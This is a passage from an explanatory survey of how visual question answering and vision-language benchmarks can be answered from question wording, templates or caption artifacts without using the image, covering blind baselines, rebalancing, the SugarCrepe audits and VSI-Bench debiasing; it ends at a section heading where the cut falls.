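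Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defended this family of methods. A network usually receives a processed description of the photo, which may omit the object the question is about. In that case, telling the network to look at the object can't help. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods worked much better. The 2020 result is therefore strong evidence against the gains reported on VQA-CP, but weaker evidence against the idea of guiding a network's attention.

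### Did the improvements carry over?

If a method makes a network rely more on the photo, it should also help on other tests where the usual answer is wrong. Dancette and colleagues checked this on the exceptions to their rules about words and objects, applying seven methods to the same base network. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the base network and four of the methods. RUBi and LMH reduce what a network learns from questions that are easy to guess, CSS adds altered training examples, and the last row is Teney and colleagues' random-photo penalty.

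| Method | VQA-CP | All VQA v2 questions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | 39.74 | 63.52 | 33.91 |
| RUBi | 44.23 | 61.88 | 32.25 |
| LMH | 52.05 | 61.15 | 34.26 |
| LMH with CSS | 58.95 | 53.55 | 34.36 |
| Random-photo penalty | 55.37 | 63.34 | 34.41 |

One method gained 19 points on VQA-CP but less than half a point on the exceptions, and it lost ten points overall. Across all seven methods, the change on the exceptions ranged from −1.66 to +0.50 points.

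Results on template-generated questions were similar. *Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) built a test from GQA, whose questions a program generates from descriptions of photos, and measured accuracy on rare answers separately. A version of RUBi left accuracy on rare answers unchanged at 42.1%.

A method might also remove one shortcut and leave others in place. Si, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut*, therefore built nine tests from VQA v2, each for a different clue or combination of clues. The clues include the question's opening words, an important word later in the question, and an object in the photo. Each test contains questions whose answers are rare given its clue or combination. The researchers left the training data unaltered and chose settings without using the rare-answer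 tests. LMH then averaged 45.85% and Zhu and colleagues' method 45.62%, while the base network alone scored 46.80%. When Si and colleagues chose settings on the test questions instead, Zhu and colleagues' method scored slightly higher than the base network, as critics of that practice would expect.

LXMERT, a network pretrained on a large collection of images and text, averaged 53.70% and beat the base network and all the methods built on it on all nine tests. It had no special protection against language priors, and on VQA-CP it scored below several methods that did. Better general training seems to have helped more than trying to suppress a particular shortcut.

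Aishwarya Agrawal, who led the VQA-CP paper, also moved on to broader tests. In *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering*, Agrawal, Kajić and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that knowing how a test like VQA-CP is built can create an inflated sense of progress. They trained models on one dataset and tested them on others, without controlling which patterns changed. Accuracy always fell, by at least 5.3 points for the models they compared. Some of the loss came from strict grading that rejected correct answers worded differently, but a gap remained when people judged the answers. Models trained on VQA v2 lost the least, so rebalanced data may still be among the better training data.

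### One clue at a time

Work on text shows why balancing can't remove every shortcut. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argued that in complex language tasks, no simple feature, such as a single word, should predict the answer by itself. In a perfectly balanced dataset, every word would appear equally often with each possible answer, so if there were two answers, each would have a probability of one half given any word.

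Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, showed that rebalancing still leaves shortcuts. In their example, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can memorise the four pairs and label them all correctly without learning what "not" does. It then mislabels "not very good" as positive, because the phrase contains "very good".

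The designer could also balance pairs of words by adding a second copy of each phrase with the opposite label. But "very good" would then be positive half the time and negative half the time, leaving nothing to learn. The same happens with longer texts if the designer balances every combination of words up to the full length.

A designer can guarantee that a chosen clue doesn't predict the answer by itself, but can't guarantee this for all combinations of clues, because the whole question and the whole photo together have to determine the answer. The pairs in VQA v2 stop the question alone from determining the answer, yet "what", "sport" and a racket in the photo still predict "tennis". Adding photos with rackets and other sports would weaken that rule, but there are many more like it. Dancette and colleagues worked with about 13,000 question words and 1,600 kinds of object, which gives about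 20.8 million possible word-object pairs, before counting longer combinations.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that every such pattern should be removed from training data. People rely on typical facts when they lack information, and a model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow has a sensible answer when a photo is too dark to show the colour. This objection to balancing training data has less force for test data, because an evaluator who wants to measure vision can leave yellow bananas out of the test without changing what the model has learned.

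## What goes wrong when questions are made from captions or articles?

Questions generated from captions or news articles can only cover what the writers put down, which is a small part of what they saw or knew. Someone describing a photo of a kitchen will mention the cat on the table and leave out the number of cupboard doors. Questions made from that description will be about the cat, which makes them easier than questions about everything in the kitchen. The programs that generate the questions also parse some sentences incorrectly, which adds mistakes that weren't in the original text.

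### From caption to question

Ren and colleagues made COCO-QA with a program that turns photo captions into questions. Given the caption "Two children are flying a yellow kite in a park and a dog is chasing a ball", the program splits it at the "and" between the two full sentences and changes "a" to "the". It can make four types of question from the first half.

| Type | What the program does | Question | Answer |
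|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Replaces a noun with "what" and moves "what" and the verb to the front | What are two children flying in the park? | kite |
| Number | Replaces a number with "how many" | How many children are flying the yellow kite in the park? | two |
| Colour | Finds a colour and its noun, and puts the noun into a fixed question | What is the color of the kite? | yellow |
| Location | Looks for a noun in a phrase that starts with "in" | Where are two children flying the yellow kite? | park |

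A few extra rules prevent mistakes. For example, the program filters out clothing when it looks for locations, so "a man in a suit" doesn't produce a question about where the man is. About 70% of the finished questions are about objects, 17% about colours, 7% about numbers and 6% about locations.

Real captions are often longer and less tidy than this one. In their review of the field, *Visual Question Answering*, Kafle and Kanan (2016) describe many COCO-QA questions as ungrammatical and some as completely unintelligible. One of their examples begins "What does an intersection show on one side and two double-decker buses", and its answer is "building". The caption presumably listed a building, the buses and another vehicle, and the program removed the first item, leaving a list that no longer made sense.

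### Why the answers are predictable

Ren and colleagues knew that a few common answers could dominate the dataset, so their program dropped very rare answers and became less likely to accept a question the more often it had already used that question's answer. This reduced the share of the most common answers in the test from 24.98% to 7.30%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question also scores 7.30%.

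But a simple model given only the words of the question still scored 37.5%. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of this model, a model given the photo and the type of question but not its wording, and a model given both the photo and the full question.

| Question type | Question only | Photo and question type | Photo and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 37.3 | 40.7 | 58.7 |
| Number | 43.6 | 29.3 | 44.1 |
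| Colour | 34.8 | 42.7 | 52.0 |
| Location | 40.8 | 44.2 | 49.4 |
| All | 37.5 | 43.0 | 55.9 |

On number questions the photo added half a point. On the others it helped much more, so COCO-QA did measure some visual ability.

One reason for the high question-only score is repetition. About 23% of the test questions also appear in the training data, four-fifths of them with the same answer. Another reason is that people write captions about what strikes them. Sinks usually hold soap or dishes, but few people would write a caption about that. When asked "What is sitting in a sink in the rest room?", the question-only model correctly answered "cat", while two models that received the photo answered "toilet".

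The same habit explains how a model could score 43% without reading the question. Most photos show many objects, but a caption names only a few, so a model can often succeed by naming the most prominent object. A comparison in *Generating Natural Questions About an Image* (2016) shows that COCO captions mostly name the objects in view, and that these objects are often the answers in COCO-QA.

Selection can also raise the score of a model that takes no shortcut at all. Suppose a photo contains 20 facts that someone could ask about. Captions mention each of 4 prominent facts half of the time, and each of the other 16 only 2% of the time. A model that gets 90% of the prominent facts right and 30% of the others would answer 42% of all 20 correctly. If captions mention fact *i* with probability *mᵢ* and the model gets it right with probability *aᵢ*, its expected score on caption questions is

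Σ *mᵢaᵢ* / Σ *mᵢ* = (4 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 16 × 0.02 × 0.3) / (4 × 0.5 + 16 × 0.02) ≈ 82%.

The numbers are invented, but Ren and colleagues did expect objects in captions to be easier to detect than the objects people asked about in DAQUAR. They wanted questions that a model could answer from a rough understanding of the image. So COCO-QA is a reasonable test of whether a model can recognise the main things in a photo, but it doesn't reliably show how well the model would answer whatever a person might ask.

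Better programs can fix the grammar without recovering what the caption left out. *All You May Need for VQA are Image Captions* (2022) used a newer method to make training questions from captions. A model trained on them scored 61.1% on VQA v2, whose questions were written by people, so captions contain much useful information. Such models did worst on questions beginning "What time?", probably because captions rarely mention the time.

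### Blanking out names in the news

News summaries have the same selection problem, although the CNN and Daily Mail reading test was carefully designed to stop models from guessing answers from general knowledge. Hermann and colleagues replaced every name with a code. In the earlier invented example, "Divers recovered the bell of the Marigold", the ship might become "ent12" throughout the article, and the model would have to choose "ent12" over the codes for other people, places and things. A program grouped different mentions of the same entity under one code and shuffled the codes each time it loaded the question, so a model couldn't learn that "ent12" was usually a ship. Hermann and colleagues concluded that performance on the test "truly measures reading comprehension capability".

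The simple baselines published with the CNN dataset gave some reason for doubt. An average CNN article has about 26 entities, so picking one at random would be right about 4% of the time. Picking the one that the article mentions most often was right 33.2% of the time, and excluding entities already named in the question raised this to 39.3%. The questions were made from summaries, which are usually about the main people in a story, and articles mention those people often.

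Another baseline compared the words around the blank with the words around each candidate in the article. It scored 50.9% on CNN and 55.5% on the Daily Mail, while the best neural networks scored 63.8% and 69.0%. The match can be very close, as with the question "Tom Hanks is friends with X's manager, Scooter Brown" and the article's "he is good friends with Scooter Brown, manager for Carly Rae Jepson". Hermann and colleagues noted that Daily Mail summaries often reuse the article's wording in this way.

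In *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) sorted 100 CNN questions into categories by hand to find out what kind of reading the test required. They also built a neural network and a classifier that used eight kinds of hand-chosen clue, such as how often the article mentions an entity. The table shows how many questions fell into each category and how many of those each system answered correctly.

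| What the question required | Questions | Classifier correct | Network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the exact words around the blank | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Recognising a paraphrase of one sentence | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Using partial clues, such as shared words | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Combining several sentences | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unanswerable because the program had mixed up entities | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard, even for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

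Only two questions required several sentences of the article to answer, although Hermann and colleagues had thought most did. Another 25 were broken, ambiguous or too hard for a person to answer with confidence. Replacing names with codes had prevented one kind of guessing but introduced a new kind of error. In one question, about a rapper who cancels a show for a college fraternity, the program had given the fraternity one code in the question and a different code in the article.

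The network got 74 of the 100 questions right, including 70 of the 75 that a person could reasonably answer. Its score on the full CNN test was 73.6%, so Chen and colleagues concluded that it was close to the ceiling. The exact ceiling is uncertain, because an estimate from 100 questions can easily be off by eight points in either direction, and a model can guess some broken questions correctly. An average of five networks reached 77.6%. Still, *Text Understanding with the Attention Sum Reader Network* (2016) cites Chen and colleagues' analysis and suggests that its own combined models might also be near the maximum.

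The score of 74% was therefore misleading. It understated how well the network did on questions with a clear answer, 93% of which it got right. It also exaggerated what those answers showed about reading, since nearly all of them required only finding and matching one passage.

Partial-input tests are a poor way to find this weakness, because a model can't match a CNN question to a sentence in the passage when either the question or the passage is missing. In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) ran such tests on several reading datasets and judged CNN better constructed than the Children's Book Test. The Children's Book Test deletes a word from the sentence that follows a 20-sentence passage, and models did about as well with only the last of those 20 sentences as with all of them.

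### Pairing true captions with false ones

Captions can also be the answer options. In one common test, a model receives a photo and must choose between a true caption and a slightly different false one, such as "a red cup beside a blue plate" and "a blue cup beside a red plate". Both contain the same words, so recognising a cup, a plate and two colours isn't enough. Researchers call this kind of false caption a hard negative, and they call the ability to work out how the parts fit together compositionality.

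Photo captions provide true statements about the photos but no false ones, so a program has to generate the false ones. Three widely used tests, ARO, CREPE and VL-CheckList, contain false captions made by rules that replaced, swapped or shuffled words or added "not", with no check that the result was plausible. These captions include "The grass is eating the horse", "Empty zebras" and "Books the looking at people are".

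Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested whether a model could spot these captions without the photos. They had two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, each choose the caption it rated higher. They compared the results with those of 17 versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. On nine of ten tasks from the three tests, at least one text-only model beat every version of CLIP. On ARO's questions about attributes, for example, the plausibility model scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model 63.4%. The exception was VL-CheckList's questions about objects, where CLIP won by 87.9% to 82.5%.

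### Rebuilding the false captions

Hsieh and colleagues then made a replacement test, SugarCrepe, from COCO captions. They asked ChatGPT to write false captions that were grammatical and made sense. An old rule had turned "Two adult bears play fight in the water" into bears fighting "in the soda", while ChatGPT wrote "A flock of ducks play fight in the water". People checked the captions against the photos, because a changed caption can still be true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" doesn't make a caption false if the child in the photo is a girl.

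The last step removed some pairs to even out the ratings. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the false caption's rating from the true caption's, once for plausibility (*g*₁) and once for grammar (*g*₂). They divided the values of (*g*₁, *g*₂) into a grid and kept as many pairs from each cell as from its mirror image at (−*g*₁, −*g*₂). If 40 pairs had differences near (0.3, 0.1) and 10 had differences near (−0.3, −0.1), they kept 10 of each. Choosing the higher-rated caption would then be right half of the time. On the 7,512 remaining pairs, the two text-only models scored between 49% and 50%.

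The new test changed how useful NegCLIP, a method that trains CLIP to reject false captions, appeared to be. To make the comparison fair, Hsieh and colleagues applied the old rules to the same COCO captions they had used for SugarCrepe. The table compares ordinary CLIP training on COCO with NegCLIP, which was trained with false captions from the old rules. Each row shows percent accuracy for the closest match between the training and test captions.

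| Type of false caption | Old rules, CLIP | Old rules, NegCLIP | SugarCrepe, CLIP | SugarCrepe, NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Swapped words | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| Added "not" (old) or added details (new) | 61.2 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

With the old rules, NegCLIP gained 17 to 38 points and came close to human accuracy. On SugarCrepe it gained 0.3 to 5.4. The last row is a weak comparison, since learning to reject "not" shouldn't help much with rejecting a caption that mentions an extra dog. The first two rows are stronger evidence that most of the gain came from recognising captions that a rule had produced. On swapped words, where people score 99.5%, NegCLIP still scored 23 points lower.

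### Text-only models beat SugarCrepe too

Even after the repair, a model can score well on SugarCrepe without seeing the images. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reported that text-only baselines failed on it, but Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) tried other text-only models in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, an audit of 17 such tests. Their best one, a captioning model that received no images during the test, averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, while a standard CLIP model with the images averaged 72.9%.

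Length gave many answers away. When ChatGPT made a caption false by adding an object or a description, the false caption was usually the longer one. A language model scores a caption by adding up the log-probability of each word given the words before it:

log *P*(caption) = Σ log *P*(*wordᵢ* | earlier words).

Every term in the sum is zero or negative, so longer captions tend to get lower totals. Choosing the caption with the higher total from the language model LLaMA 2 gave the right answer for 92% of the added objects. When Udandarao and colleagues divided each total by the caption's length, accuracy fell to 16%.

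The true captions also had a recognisable style, since people had written them and ChatGPT had written or edited the false ones. Further training on COCO captions raised a captioning model's average score from 78.8% to 82.3%, even though the model had never seen an image. On replaced objects, though, CLIP scored 90.9% and no blind model scored above 71.6%, so that part of SugarCrepe still tested something that wasn't in the text.

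The filtering step had made the differences undetectable only to the models used for it. The grammar model used for filtering averaged 52.7% in the audit, but two closely related models averaged about 68%, and a different language model reached 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source and having models match several captions with several images at once. Some researchers were still relying on the repair. *Visual Perturbation and Adaptive Hard Negative Contrastive Learning for Compositional Reasoning* (2025), published a month before the audit, describes SugarCrepe as avoiding the biases of the older rules.

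Newer tests control the text more tightly. *Auto-Comp* (2026) generates the true captions by program as well, then swaps words so that both versions have the same length and complexity. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) filters out false captions to which language models assign a much higher or lower probability than the true one. *CompoSET* (2026) tests models with single controlled edits. All 22 CLIP-style models in its comparison scored at or below chance, though frontier models did better. Training on false captions did not carry over to edited images, which supports Hsieh and colleagues' doubts about NegCLIP.

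### Questions about videos

Researchers have also used programs to turn video captions into questions. Two widely used datasets made this way are MSVD-QA, with about 50,000 questions on 1,970 clips, and MSRVTT-QA, with 243,000 questions on 10,000 clips. *Self-Adaptive Sampling for Efficient Video Question-Answering on Image--Text Models* (2023) discusses two MSVD-QA questions about the same clip. One asks what a small dog is playing with, and the other asks "what wildly plays with a ball?". Anyone can guess the answers without watching. Both answers may also be visible in a single frame, so answering correctly needn't involve following events over time.

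MSRVTT-QA has conversion errors like those in COCO-QA. *Towards Fast Adaptation of Pretrained Contrastive Models for Multi-channel Video-Language Retrieval* (2022) reports a hand check of 50 MSRVTT-QA items, which found grammatical errors in 24% of the questions and ambiguity in 10%. In 12% of the items, the answer didn't fit the video or was too vague to judge. The figures are rough because the sample is small, but the researchers considered the problems serious enough to exclude MSRVTT-QA from their comparison.

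Later tests used language models for the conversion. *MVBench* (2023) used ChatGPT to write questions for videos whose source datasets had none. *Lost in Time* (2024), which criticized MVBench and introduced a replacement test, gives examples of MVBench questions that can be answered from a single frame, wrong options that describe scenes that never occur in the video, and a few items with only one option.

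The broadest evidence comes from *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 115 multiple-choice video tests with questions from many kinds of source. On 35 of them, a method that used no frames came within five points of what Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, scored with 32 frames from the video. This happened on 34% of tests released in 2025 and 2026, compared with 19% of older ones. Song and colleagues suggest that questions written by language models may be part of the reason, but the audit doesn't isolate their effect.

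They also tested whether captions could replace the video. A captioning model described each of the 32 frames without knowing the question, and Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, answered from the descriptions. On 23 of 78 tests that had survived the earlier checks, its score came within five points of the score with the video, and on 9 it was higher. The score from a single frame came that close on only 8. Many of the questions therefore ask about things an ordinary description would mention, as one would expect if they were made from descriptions. But the comparison favours the captions, because they covered 32 frames instead of one and a different model answered from them.

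## What goes wrong when questions are made from templates?

A template question gets its answer from a structured list of what a scene contains, so it can ask about things few people would mention in a caption, such as the number of cupboard doors. Its grammar is also more reliable because people wrote the templates. But any pattern that comes from the rules or the scenes repeats throughout the test. A designer who also controls the scenes can prevent more of these patterns.

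### Inventing the scenes as well as the questions

CLEVR, the test with cubes, spheres and cylinders, is close to the best case for questions made from templates. Johnson and colleagues' program starts with a random list of three to ten objects and gives each object one of three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Graphics software then turns the list into a picture. General knowledge doesn't help answer the questions, because cubes in these pictures are no more likely to be red than blue.

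To write a question, the program fills in a template and runs the matching steps on the list. It discards "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if there are several cubes to the right of the sphere, because the question has no single answer. It also discards the question if the scene has only one cube, because the sphere is then irrelevant. Finally, it evens out the answers within each family of templates by rejecting some questions with common answers.

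The table shows how well this worked, using accuracy figures in percent collected in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* (2017).

| Question type | Most common answer | Network, question only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an attribute, such as colour | 36.0 | 36.8 | 95.0 |
| Comparing attributes of two objects | 51.3 | 51.8 | 96.0 |
| Whether an object exists | 50.2 | 61.1 | 96.6 |
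| Counting | 34.6 | 41.7 | 86.7 |
| Comparing two counts | 51.0 | 69.8 | 86.5 |
| All | 41.8 | 46.8 | 92.6 |

On the first two types, reading the question gave the network almost no advantage over always giving the most common answer. On the other three it helped, probably because longer descriptions fit fewer objects. In a scene with ten random objects, the chance of at least one red cube is 1 − (1 − 1/24)¹⁰, or about 35%. For a large red metal cube it is 1 − (1 − 1/96)¹⁰, or about 10%. The program can balance "yes" and "no" across a whole family of templates, but the answers will still lean towards "yes" for short descriptions and "no" for long ones. The same pattern helps the network compare counts, since the group with the longer description is usually smaller.

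Johnson and colleagues also used their control over the generator to study how models answered with the picture. For each question, they searched for the shortest series of steps that gave the same answer. If a scene has two cubes and both are brown, a model can answer "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" without finding the cylinder. Networks made more errors as this shortest series grew, but the full length of the question made no clear difference. Counting the steps in a template therefore overstates how much reasoning its questions require.

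In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained networks on scenes where cubes came in four colours and cylinders in the other four, then swapped the colours for the test. The best network's accuracy at naming the colours of cubes and cylinders fell from 85% to 51%. The network had partly learned to infer colour from shape, which a test using only the questions would not detect.

By mid-2017, the network in *Learning Visual Reasoning Without Strong Priors* had passed the human score on CLEVR. Johnson and colleagues had warned against treating high accuracy on CLEVR as a goal in itself, because a hand-built system that knew the dataset's few shapes and colours might score well and still fail on real scenes.

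### Smoothing the answers for real photos

Real photos contain the patterns that CLEVR leaves out, such as apples usually being red. For *GQA*, Hudson and Manning (2019) generated 22 million questions about 113,000 photos from lists of the objects, attributes and relationships in each one. When a question is about something that isn't in the photo, their program picks a plausible alternative. If a girl is eating cake, the question might be "Is the girl eating ice cream?", so a model can't answer "no" just because the question is absurd.

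The program then evens out the answers, first within broad groups such as all colour questions and then within narrow ones such as the colours of apples. In each group, it randomly removes questions with the most common answer until their ratio to all the other questions is within a set limit. It then applies the same limit to the top two answers combined, and continues down the list. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions about apple colours have the answer "red" and the limit is two to one. The first step keeps 400 of the 800, which lowers the share of "red" from 80% to 67%. Further limits preserve the order of the answers by frequency, so "red" remains the most common.

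This increased the entropy of the answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are, by 72% and, with some further filtering, cut the dataset to 1.7 million questions. A network given only the questions still scored 41.07% (the paper's abstract gives 42.1%), compared with 54.06% for the best network given the photos as well and 89.3% for people. The question-only network scored 22.7% on open questions and 61.9% on questions with two possible answers. Hudson and Manning put the corresponding figures for VQA v2, the set with paired photos, at 27% and 67%. The two datasets' questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but the improvement looks modest.

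Hudson and Manning deliberately left in some of the remaining guessability to keep real-world tendencies in a weaker form. Tong, Brown and colleagues (2024) later found in *Cambrian-1* that newer models scored nearly 40 points above random guessing on GQA without the photos, and took this as a sign of strong language bias. But random guessing is easy to beat on open questions in a dataset with 1,878 possible answers.

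The generator was more useful for checking whether a model contradicts itself. If the answer to "What color is the apple?" is "red", the program can derive that the answer to "Is the apple green?" is "no". Hudson and Manning took the questions a model had answered correctly and measured its accuracy on other questions whose answers followed from them. People scored 98.4%, the best network 81.6% and the question-only network 68.7%. A lucky guess helps a model less on this measure, because the model also has to get the related questions right.

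### How reasonable rules create shortcuts

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench apply templates to real scenes, with less control over the answers. Tong and colleagues made CV-Bench's 2,638 questions from images with existing labels. The questions ask how many objects there are, where one object is relative to another, and which of two objects is closer to the camera or to a third object. People inspected every question and removed unclear or incorrect ones. Yang and colleagues also had people review VSI-Bench, and they spread the correct answers as evenly as possible among the option letters. Neither human review nor balancing the letters prevents a model from guessing the answer from the objects a question mentions.

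For example, VSI-Bench leaves out counting questions with the answer "1", which could be too easy. This made "2" the smallest possible answer, which helps explain why it is correct so often. The scoring rule makes guessing "2" even more rewarding, because it gives partial credit for numerical answers that are close. For a prediction *ŷ* and a true value *y*, the score is

MRA = (1/10) Σ 1(|*ŷ* − *y*|/*y* < *t*), with *t* = 0.05, 0.10, …, 0.50.

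The score is the share of ten error limits that the answer stays within. If a model answers "2" when the correct answer is 3, its error is 33%, which is within four of the ten limits, so it earns 40% credit. According to *ReVSI* (2026), an audit and reconstruction of VSI-Bench, always answering "2" scores 62% on counting.

Brown and colleagues examined the CV-Bench questions about which object is closer to the camera. Books were the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mentioned them, and bookcases in none of 42. Presumably people often photograph books on a table in front of them, while bookcases stand against the wall. A model could answer these questions from the names of the objects alone.

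Sizes are predictable too. The dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90.4 cm along their longest side, with a standard deviation of only 3.4 cm. Ceiling lights average 71.8 cm with a standard deviation of 55.8 cm, so their size is much harder to guess from the object's name. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple prediction program, on features such as an object's type and the average size of that type in other questions. It scored 61.4% on size questions without any video, compared with 29.9% for always giving the most common answer.

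Some designers still rely on spreading the correct answers evenly across the options. *From Hallucination to Grounding* (Li and Yu, 2026) introduces a template-based spatial test whose correct answers are almost equally divided among A, B, C and D. Li and Yu write that this guarantees models "cannot artificially inflate their scores via statistical guessing". It does stop a model from gaining by always choosing C, but not from gaining by always choosing the same object, such as the book, wherever it is listed.

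### Training on the test set

An ordinary blind test measures what a model can already answer without the image, but it can miss patterns that a model would learn from similar questions. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend that designers "train on the test set" before releasing it. They randomly divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only language model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and correct answers in four of them, and score it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is answered by a model that wasn't trained on it.

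The researchers compare the result with the same model's score before training. The score is the probability the model gives to the correct option on multiple-choice questions, and the partial-credit score described above on numerical ones. If the model improves, it must have learned something from the other test questions that helps it answer without images. The table shows the results in percent, along with how many multiple-choice questions OpenAI's GPT-4o answered correctly without images.

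| Test | Before training | After training | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

Training the text-only model raised its scores by far the most on the two template-based tests. It brought no gain on MMMU, which covers academic subjects and doesn't use templates, although GPT-4o answered more than half of MMMU's questions without images, probably from knowledge it already had. MMStar's designers selected its questions to require images. Before training, the text-only model scored about the same on MMStar (24.2%) as on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5%), so an ordinary blind test would have rated the two alike. Training then added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6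 on the VSI-Bench questions.

The CV-Bench gain ranges from about 13 to 18 points across repeated runs and different scoring rules, and the MMMU gain becomes +5.4 if one counts correct answers instead of averaging probabilities. Several VSI-Bench questions can concern the same room, which might help the model on the fifth part. But when Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room together, the gain was still 17.0 points.

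A more basic limitation is that the text-only model trains on correct answers from the test, which a model taking the test normally never sees. The 42.7% is therefore an estimate of how much the wording can reveal to someone who knows the patterns, and doesn't mean that other models score this much by guessing. A small gain doesn't prove that a test is sound either, since a stronger model might find more patterns.

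### Learning the same patterns from training data

A model can learn a test's patterns without seeing the test, because developers can use the same templates to make training questions. If the rules leave out counts of one, "2" will probably be the most common answer in the training questions too. Beds and dishwashers will also be about the same size. Checking the training data for copies of test questions wouldn't reveal the problem. The same could happen with any test whose templates developers can copy, including one about biology.

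Brown and colleagues tested this by making 10,000 questions with VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms from the same collections of scans. They fine-tuned (further trained) LLaVA-Video-7B, an open video model, on these questions. Its VSI-Bench score rose from 36.7% to 57.1% with the videos and from 25.9% to 44.7% without them. The advantage of seeing the videos thus grew only from 10.8 to 12.4 points.

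The second pair of scores shows that nearly all of the gain was possible without understanding space, though someone who saw only the first pair would probably conclude that the model had become much better at it. However, the second pair doesn't show how the model answers when it has the videos. It might have learned both to count objects and to guess when it can't see them.

*ReVSI* looked for more direct evidence by removing every video frame that showed the object in a counting question. The rest of the room was still visible, and the correct answer was always 0. People got all of these questions right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, got 55.8% right, but two models fine-tuned from it on spatial questions, SpaceR-7B and VST-7B, got only 8.1% and 1.1%. When the video was completely black, the general model got 99.8% right and the fine-tuned ones got 14.6% and 0.4%.

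The fine-tuned models therefore reported objects when there was no sign of them. A program that writes questions from a list of the objects in a room has no reason to ask about absent ones, so training on its questions may teach a model never to answer 0. The models may still use the video when it does show the objects, but their gains on ordinary counting questions look doubtful. Fine-tuning raised VST-7B's counting score on VSI-Bench from 36.8% to 72.0%, while on *ReVSI*'s new questions the score fell from 36.9% to 35.4%.

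### Removing the guessable questions

Brown and colleagues also made a smaller version of VSI-Bench, called VSI-Bench-Debiased. They filtered each type of question separately, removing, for example, questions about objects whose size is close to the average for that kind of object. This removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The table shows LLaVA-Video-7B's scores in percent before and after fine-tuning on the 10,000 template questions.

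| | Original, with video | Original, blind | Debiased, with video | Debiased, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 36.7 | 25.9 | 31.3 | 20.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 57.1 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| Gain | +20.4 | +18.8 | +17.4 | +11.7 |

Removing questions that are easy to guess naturally lowers a blind score, but the fine-tuned model's score with video fell less, so the difference between the two scores grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. To check whether the smaller test alone explained this, Brown and colleagues removed a random 54% of the questions in each of ten trials. The difference stayed at 12.4 points on average. For Cambrian-S, another model trained for spatial questions, the filters widened the difference from 19.2 to 26.0 points, compared with 19.4 after random removal. Models that started with low blind scores changed little.

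The researchers also automated the process with iterative bias pruning, which they adapted from an earlier filtering method called AFLite. It removes a batch of the questions that are easiest to guess, scores the remaining ones again and repeats. It rescores them because removing questions can create new patterns. For example, if most questions with the answer "2" are removed, "3" might become the best guess. With the same number of questions removed, the automated method widened the fine-tuned model's difference to between 14.1 and 14.7 points, so it beat random removal but not the handwritten filters.

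Which questions count as guessable also depends on the program used to identify them. In one comparison, the language model flagged 200 questions for removal and the random forest flagged 1,000, but only 68 were on both lists, compared with about 39 expected by chance. There is therefore no single correct set of questions to remove.

Filtering also changed the mix of questions. It removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction, leaving 54, but only 2.3% of the easy ones. A change in a model's score may therefore reflect the new mix, so Brown and colleagues released the filtered set as a separate test rather than a replacement for VSI-Bench. They didn't repeat the training procedure on it to look for new patterns. Many shortcuts clearly remain, because fine-tuning still adds 11.7 points to the blind score.

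Later work uses the set to support claims about spatial ability. *Ouroboros-Spatial* (2026) reports that one of its models scored 63.3% on VSI-Bench and 57.0% on the debiased version, and treats the small drop of 6.3 points as evidence of real spatial understanding. But LLaVA-Video-7B dropped by 5.4 points before any template training, so the size of a drop is weak evidence by itself. *SpatialDuet* (2026) more usefully compares two models on the same questions. Its model beat Cambrian-S-3B by 6.87 points on its subset of the VSI-Bench questions, and by a similar margin after the guessable ones were removed.

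*ReTAC* (2026) uses the debiased set as a main benchmark and gives each of the eight tasks equal weight, which partly corrects for the changed mix. It also gives equal weight to the three difficulty levels of the relative direction task, so each of the 54 medium questions counts about four times as much as each of the 212 easy ones. A few lucky guesses on medium questions can noticeably affect the score.

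### When the list is wrong

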